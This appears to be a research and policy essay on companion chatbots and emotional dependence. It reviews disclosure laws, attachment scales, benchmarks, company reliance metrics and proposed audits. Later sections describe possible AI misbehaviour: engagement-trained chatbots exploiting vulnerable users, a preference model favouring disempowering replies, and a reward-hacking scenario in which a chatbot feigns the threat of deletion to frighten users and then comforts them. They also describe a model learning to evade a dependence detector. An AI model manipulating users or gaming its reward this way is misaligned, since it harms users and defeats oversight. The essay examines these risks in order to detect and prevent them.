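Reminders might also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they have nobody else may hear "you are not talking to a human" as a reminder that they are alone. If the notice interrupts a conversation about suicide, they might stop talking before the chatbot refers them to a crisis line. China's rules increase this risk because the most attached users would see the most reminders. When a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must use pop-ups or other prominent notices to remind that user that an AI is producing the replies.

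This argument is plausible but largely untested. The German experiments on the AI label covered only first conversations, and the people who changed their ratings in the counselling study had been deceived. Neither shows how a notice in the third hour of a conversation affects someone who already knows they are talking to an AI. The claim that repeated notices reduce dependence is no better supported.

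SB 243's notice for minors tells them that the chatbot is artificial and suggests a break, but only the suggestion gives them something to do. A short notice at the start, a suggestion to pause after a long session and an easy exit would avoid repeatedly telling lonely people what they already know.

### Choice, and the value of a companion

Adults have a strong claim to decide for themselves whether to keep company with a chatbot. According to Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), the earlier New York and California laws leave intimacy with AI to the user's choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the draft of China's measures treats users as vulnerable and seeks to protect their social relationships. The new American laws for minors have narrowed this contrast, but it still holds for adults.

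The autonomy objection is much stronger against a ban on warmth or emotional reliance than against a ban on obstructing users who try to leave a conversation. Banning warmth or reliance would override the judgement of an adult who wants a warm companion and benefits from it. A rule against obstruction protects a decision the user has already made. Someone who enjoys a companion's affection loses nothing important under that rule and can still choose to stay.

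Rules for children can also reduce adults' privacy. New York's law requires adults to pass an age check before they can use the restricted features. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that operators must offer several ways to verify age, including at least one that doesn't need a government identity document, and must delete the age data afterwards.

Some protections might make a chatbot worse at helping a child. From January, New York will bar chatbots from using information about a minor's mental health or personal life that they acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The rule would stop a companion from exploiting a confession for months. It would also seem to stop a chatbot from considering that a girl mentioned self-harm the day before, because the law, unlike California's memory rule, contains no exception for safety.

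The restrictions on what a chatbot may express could also face constitutional challenges. A federal executive order from December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on free speech grounds, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. The order does not overturn any state law. New York's ban on personal opinions seems more vulnerable than a rule about time limits would be, because it restricts the content of a chatbot's messages.

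Most of these laws also overlook attached users' interest in not losing a companion suddenly. A company that shuts down an app can upset its most attached users far more than one that asks them to stay. Even a change to a companion can cause distress, as the reaction of Replika users to losing erotic roleplay suggests. China's measures require providers to tell users in advance when they plan to close a service, or to publish a notice promptly if they can't give advance warning. The companion laws in California and New York have no such rule.

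## Tests that could detect exploitation of bonding

No existing test covers all four steps from a chatbot's cue to exploitation. Researchers use questionnaires to measure how attached people feel to AI and benchmarks to grade a chatbot's replies. Companies search real conversations for signs of dependence. None of these methods measures bodily responses, and most capture only a single moment or conversation.

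### Questionnaires about attachment to AI

The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) has seven statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Yang and Oshio developed it with Chinese participants and described it in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* (2025). Four statements measure attachment anxiety, such as needing shows of affection from an AI to feel accepted. The other three measure avoidance, such as preferring not to get too close to an AI.

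In the main study of 242 people, the answers fitted this two-part structure well (a comparative fit index of 0.992, where 1 is perfect). Internal consistency, meaning how well the statements in each part agree with one another, was 0.69 for anxiety and 0.79 for avoidance. Scores taken a month apart correlated at 0.69 for both parts. That is good enough to compare groups but not to monitor one person. Anxiety scores had a standard deviation of 1.26, so the smallest change in one person's score that would stand out from measurement error is:

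1.96 × √2 × 1.26 × √(1 − 0.69) ≈ 1.9 points

A user would have to move almost two points on a seven-point scale before a researcher could be confident that anything had changed.

The scale also leaves out much of attachment. None of its seven statements is about missing the AI or preferring it to another. Yang and Oshio tried a statement about worry over becoming dependent on AI, but dropped it after a statistical analysis of the answers. Anxiety scores were unrelated to how often people used AI (correlation of −0.03).

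Waseda University, where the researchers work, announced that nearly 75 per cent of participants in this research turned to AI for advice. This popular figure is easy to misread because it comes from a pilot survey of 56 people, only 20 per cent of whom wanted to be with an AI when they were upset. The researchers counted AI as a "safe haven" for anyone who chose it on either question, which brought the total to 77 per cent. Most of those people were asking for advice, as they might ask a search engine.

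A newer questionnaire, the AI Attachment Scale, was tested on a larger sample. *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence* (Kasturiratna and Hartanto, 2026) reports five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States, and high reliability when people retook the questionnaire. People with higher scores tended to report more loneliness and social anxiety but also greater wellbeing, so a high score is not evidence of harm.

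Questions about losing control come closer to measuring the third step to exploitation, in which a bond changes behaviour. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a scale that includes trying and failing to cut back. People with more attachment anxiety scored higher on the scale. Being unable to cut back is a problem whether or not someone feels affection for the chatbot, but researchers still have to rely on people's own reports.

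### Benchmarks that grade replies

A benchmark gives several models the same prompts and grades their answers. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours related to companionship. They graded each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. All four models they tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained a boundary.

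The original evaluation used one judge and one reply per prompt. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused INTIMA's measures with three judges, who rated each of ten behaviours as low, medium or high. All three gave different ratings in only about 1.57 per cent of cases, compared with the 22 per cent expected if they had rated at random. The low figure is reassuring, but judges agree easily when most replies plainly lack a behaviour, and they can agree on a wrong answer.

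Later benchmarks define bad replies more specifically. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a test of emotional dependence, which its developers ran on ten models with adult and teenage users. The criteria include whether the chatbot claims to be permanent, undermines the user's other relationships or encourages a teenager to keep secrets from their parents. *CompanionBench* (2026) distinguishes useful support from a warm tone, in English and Chinese. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom, whereas a benchmark that rewarded warmth alone would have ranked them near the top.

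Benchmarks can miss a chatbot that behaves badly only with certain people. In the 2024 experiment with simulated therapy users, the trained model harmed the vulnerable 2 per cent and looked normal on standard tests. Testers could reduce this problem by running every prompt several times with different user histories, such as one from a man with a busy social life and one from a man who mentions he has nobody else. ImpactBench's comparison of adults and teenagers is a first step towards this.

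They also can't show how a reply affects the person who reads it. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion* (2026), which grades models using adult attachment theory, acknowledges that its measures don't address dependence in long-term use. A reply that encourages companionship might comfort one user for an evening and keep another from phoning a friend.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on what it calls emotional reliance. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company defines this as a concerning pattern of use, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages showed signs of heightened attachment. *Who's in Charge?* cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly users, which would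 make the affected group:

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people

OpenAI warns that the estimate could change materially, because small differences in method matter a great deal when a problem is this rare.

OpenAI also tests its models before release. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in the company's emotional reliance test rose from 50.7 per cent in August 2025 to 97.6 per cent in October. But OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the improvement in everyday conversations was probably smaller in absolute terms. Clinicians who reviewed 507 replies found 42 per cent fewer undesirable ones than with the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed, so the automated score of 97.6 per cent may be less precise than it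 looks.

By 2026 OpenAI was using simulated users who respond to the model over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of messages that complied with its policy on emotional reliance as 97.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, 99.2 for GPT-5.2, 99.5 for GPT-5.3 and 96.3 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that the final drop was not statistically significant. These scores are per message, and a small difference adds up in a long conversation. If each message carried an independent risk, the chance of at least one violation in 20 replies would be:

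GPT-5.3: 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10 per cent

GPT-5.5: 1 − 0.963²⁰ ≈ 53 per cent

Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real figures would be lower. The simulated users were also trying to provoke bad replies, which most people don't do. Even so, the share of conversations with a violation would be more informative than the share of messages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a separate test for users under 18, with stricter limits on emotional reliance. OpenAI trained the model not to engage in romantic role-play with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI reports that the model scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes mental health tests for suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but no separate test for emotional reliance.

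In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz fairly objects that OpenAI's tests measure only whether a model broke the company's policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user. A chatbot that tells a lonely woman at midnight that she deserves human company complies with the policy, and it would get the same score whether or not she came back the next night.

### Finding dependence in real conversations

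*Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic researchers and their colleagues, looked for dependence in actual use. It used Claude to rate attachment, reliance and vulnerability in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Each scale had four levels, from none to severe. Severe reliance meant that a user could not function without the AI. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

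More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would meet it unless the human had chosen "severe". The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so they could not distinguish someone who had one bad night from someone who returned every night for a year.

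In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied longer chat histories donated by Character.AI and Replika users. They defined 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as letting the AI judge one's feelings, and separately listed 35 kinds of harm. Five researchers coded 114 conversations from 110 adults and found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2 per cent of conversations and harm in 10.5 per cent.

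The two studies counted very different things, so the first figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues studied companion apps, whereas Anthropic has found that companionship and role-play together make up less than 0.5 per cent of conversations with Claude. Nguyen and colleagues also counted treating the AI as a genuine companion, which appeared in 58 of the 72 conversations with any of the behaviours. They counted one person for asking a chatbot to share a story about its life as a spy. The more worrying signs were rare. Five people said they had no need to talk to others, and the researchers found one case of compulsive return. Five conversations contained 61 per cent of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

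The coders agreed well, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Agreement was lowest for compulsive return, at 0.53. The link between overreliance and harm is harder to interpret because the harms include dependency and attachment. A user who turned to a chatbot for comfort could be counted as both overreliant and harmed, which would make the two appear together more often.

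The researchers next tested whether open language models could find the behaviours automatically. With the best setup for each behaviour, the models met the researchers' standard for 12 of the 14 but detected no examples of the other two, compulsive return and having no need to talk to others. But the test used one example for every four non-examples, a much higher share than in real conversations.

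For emotional dependence, the best detector had an F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both were 78 per cent, 100 real cases and 400 others would produce 78 correct alarms and 22 false ones, a false alarm rate of 5.5 per cent. The full collection had about 178 real cases among 12,726 messages from users, so the same detector would produce roughly:

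correct alarms: 178 × 0.78 ≈ 139

false alarms: 12,548 × 0.055 ≈ 690

Only one alarm in six would be correct. This estimate may be too low, since half of the non-examples were chosen to be difficult. If those caused all the false alarms, about half of the alarms in the full collection would be correct. Either rate might be acceptable for suggesting that someone take a break, but not for cutting them off from a companion.

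### A trial of the bodily claim

None of these tools could show whether a chatbot acts on the physiology of bonding, but a trial could if the same people texted three partners in random order: a chatbot that seeks a relationship, a neutral version of the same chatbot, and a human volunteer. The British researchers who adjusted a chatbot's warmth have already shown how to make the two chatbots. Participants would text each partner for four weeks, with a gap before the next, and would know which partners were AI, as real users do.

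The researchers would take saliva before and after a session in the first and last week with each partner, always at the same time of day. A session of copying out text would show how the hormones change when people sit and type. Laboratories disagree about how to measure oxytocin, so the researchers would first need to check that their method can detect a rise. Ten minutes of running raised salivary oxytocin in earlier work, so each participant could also give samples before and after a run. If laboratory staff couldn't detect that rise, finding no change after a chat wouldn't show that oxytocin had stayed the same. The staff should extract the samples before the assay, analyse all of one person's samples together, and not know which partner each came from.

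A hormone change would show only the first step toward exploitation. To test for a bond, the researchers could give people a stressful task in the last week of the study, then let them text either their usual chatbot or an unfamiliar one that writes in the same way. If people have bonded with their usual chatbot, it should comfort them more than the unfamiliar one does.

Each four-week period would end with a planned week without the partner. Participants would rate their distress every day and give saliva samples for cortisol every morning and evening, and the researchers would compare the results with those from the week before. Losing any daily routine might upset people, so the important comparison is between losing the warm chatbot and losing the neutral one after the same amount of use. Participants could also give up part of their payment to get the partner back early. Doing so would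 be stronger evidence of a change in behaviour than saying they missed it.

Taking the chatbot away carries risks. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate closed. The trial should exclude people in crisis and restore the chatbot to anyone who asks. The number of requests would also be a useful result.

### How many people the trial would need

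The trial should be able to detect an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the size of the family dog's effect on children's salivary oxytocin. With the same multiplier of 2.8 as in the French loneliness trial, the numbers are:

the same people with both partners: (2.8 / 0.3)² ≈ 87 people

different people with each partner: 2 × (2.8 / 0.3)² ≈ 174 people per group

Most of the robot hormone studies had 19 to 83 participants. The same formulas give the smallest effect each study could reliably have detected, though they slightly underestimate it for very small samples.

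| Comparison | People | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Labrador and AIBO, same students | 19 | 0.64 |
| The same study, usable readings at the last session | 8 or 9 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| LOVOT owners and non-owners | 24 and 23 | 0.82 |
| PARO and no robot | 63 and 20 | 0.72 |
| Proposed trial, same people | 87 | 0.30 |

With 19 people, a study would have about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. We would therefore expect several of the null results on robots even if the robots had a modest effect.

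In practice, 87 people would be too few. The trial makes three comparisons between partners, so it needs a stricter significance threshold, which raises the number to about 116. If a fifth of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit 145. The calculation also measures the effect relative to how much the difference between two partners varies from person to person. Noisy oxytocin readings would increase that variation, making the same average change in the hormone harder to detect.

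Another weakness of the crossover design is that someone who grew fond of the warm chatbot in the first month might still miss it in the second. The researchers could check for this by analysing only the first partner each person had, but that would be a comparison between groups and would need 174 people for each of the three partners, or 522 in total. A hormone study of that size would be expensive, but the French trial had far more participants.

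### Audits of training for engagement

An outside trial can't show what a company's training does, because outsiders can't make two versions of a commercial chatbot that differ only in the training signal. The company could do this by training one copy of a model with an engagement signal, such as return visits, and another copy without it, then randomly assigning users to the two for several months. Because training runs vary by chance, it would ideally train several copies each way.

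The audit should record sleep, spending, time with other people and failed attempts to cut back, as well as use. A company would expect the first version to bring people back more often, since it trained the model to do that. If return visits rose and the other measures got worse, the company would be gaining from the same change that harmed its users, which would be direct evidence for the fourth step.

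It matters a great deal whether auditors look at vulnerable users separately. Suppose the engagement signal harms 2 per cent of users by 0.3 standard deviations and has no effect on the rest. The average harm is then 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 standard deviations, and the number of people the audit needs is:

everyone together: 2 × (2.8 / 0.006)² ≈ 436,000 users per group

vulnerable users only: 174 per group, from about 8,700 users per group

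A large company could run the first audit but would probably dismiss an effect of 0.006 as trivial. The second audit is 50 times smaller and would show a harm that people might notice in their own lives.

Auditors should decide who counts as vulnerable before assigning anyone to a version, which they could do with a short survey about isolation, attachment anxiety and previous trouble cutting back. Identifying vulnerable users later from their chats would bias the comparison, because one version might encourage people to confide more and so make more of them look vulnerable.

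Some audits wouldn't involve users. An auditor could give a company's reward model two chatbot replies to a user's goodbye, one friendly and one pleading, and see which scores higher. *Who's in Charge?* reports a similar check on a preference model, which plays the same role. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. A regulator could repeat the goodbye test with a user who seems independent and one who mentions having no friends.

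Companies have done little of this research in public. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its work with MIT. That work, which also included a survey of more than 4,000 users, did not compare models with different training.

### Privacy, and bodily data as a training signal

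To find dependence, a company has to analyse conversations about sex, illness and family quarrels, often involving people who never agreed to take part. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own computers so that no outside company received the chats. Anthropic's researchers used software that summarises groups of similar conversations without showing individual ones. Companies could also limit monitoring to adults who agree to it, but the most dependent users might refuse.

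A detector for dependence on a chatbot could also help a company increase it. Software that flags users who can't do without the chatbot could just as easily identify the replies that made them so attached. Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies could use such signals to increase engagement. Training a chatbot to avoid setting off the detector might also teach it subtler wording that has the same effect on users. To catch this, auditors would need a separate test that the developer never trains on.

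Data from wearables would add to the danger. Hormone tests are too slow and expensive to run after every message, but a watch can record heart rate continuously. A company could train a reward model on heart-rate data, as Chai trained one on whether users replied. In the virtual-reality experiment on persuasion, the chatbot received such readings, but the researchers did not train it on them. With training, a chatbot could learn which replies affect people's bodies and then use those replies on users who wear no sensor.

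Rewarding a chatbot for calming its users could train it to frighten them so that it can then comfort them. Suppose a company wants its companion chatbot to be calming and rewards it whenever a user's heart rate falls. If the user is already relaxed, a kind message leaves their heart rate at 70 beats per minute, and the chatbot gets no reward. If the chatbot first hints that it may be deleted tonight, the user's heart rate rises to 85. When the chatbot then says it is safe, the rate falls back to 70, and the chatbot is rewarded for the drop of 15 beats per minute.

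Comparing heart rate before and after the whole conversation would remove that incentive, but training might produce another. A safer rule would let researchers use bodily data to test a chatbot but forbid companies to train on that data. Auditors could check compliance by inspecting the reward model's inputs, including any scores the company calculated from the readings.
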